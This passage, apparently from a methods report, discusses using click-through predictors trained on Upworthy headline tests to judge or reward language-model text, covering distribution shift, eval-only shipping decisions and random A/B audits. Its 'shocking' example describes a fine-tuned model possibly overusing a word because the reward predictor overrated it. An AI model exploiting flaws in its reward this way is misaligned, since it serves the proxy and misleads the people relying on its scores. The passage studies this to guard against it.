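CALM can do little for headline tests because it needs predictions that differ between people before they see a variant, and the Upworthy archive has no information about individual visitors. Subtracting a prediction about the headline itself would add that prediction's errors to the result, because the prediction differs between the groups by design. CALM is better suited to outcomes such as health or learning, where there are few participants and a company or hospital knows a lot about each one. A general assistant also has the user's request before it answers, which may help predict whether the user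 will succeed.

### Why predictions fail on new kinds of text

Predictors work best on texts like those in past tests. Developers train language models on test results to get better and different texts, so they would most like to use a predictor on the texts where it is least reliable.

Suppose a predictor overrates headlines with the word "shocking" by 0.2 percentage points of CTR. Only 0.7% of headlines in the old tests contain the word, so the average error is about 0.001 points, too small for any check on those tests to detect. If a developer then fine-tunes a model and the word appears in 43.7% of its headlines, as it did in Wang, Sudhir and Zhou's experiment, the average error rises to 0.09 points, or about 6% of a typical CTR. If the developer used the predictor as the reward, this error may be why the model learned to use the word more often.

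Some evidence suggests that predictors stay fairly accurate when new headlines differ modestly from the training data. Jung and An removed every pair containing a headline with a question mark from the training data, then evaluated two predictors on pairs that had one. Neither lost any measurable accuracy. Training a simple classifier only on tests from before late June 2013 and evaluating it on tests from 2015 lowered its accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. Training it on an equally small sample of recent tests lowered its accuracy by 1.9 points, so most of the loss came from having less data. But people wrote all these headlines, and none had been optimised to score highly with the predictor.

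According to *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), a company must know that improvements in a model's scores predict improvements in the real outcome before it releases changes based on those scores, not only that the scores agree with human judgments of single texts. It can learn this only from many past changes of the same kind. Schultzberg examined 183 cases from the Upworthy archive and found only a weak relationship between the two improvements, although both were measured precisely. His decision rule called for an A/B test in all 183 cases.

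A predictor that passes this check can still become unreliable later. If a company releases high-scoring texts and discards low-scoring ones without testing them, it tests only the texts in between. Those tests may not reveal when high-scoring texts stop attracting readers. Schultzberg proposes running A/B tests on a random share of the changes that the company would otherwise release untested.

The company doesn't need many such audits. If the predictor's accuracy on these changes fell from about 80% to about 60%, the company would need about 36 audits with clear results to have an 80% chance of noticing the drop. It has to choose the changes at random, because staff who audit only the texts they doubt will learn little about the ones they trust.
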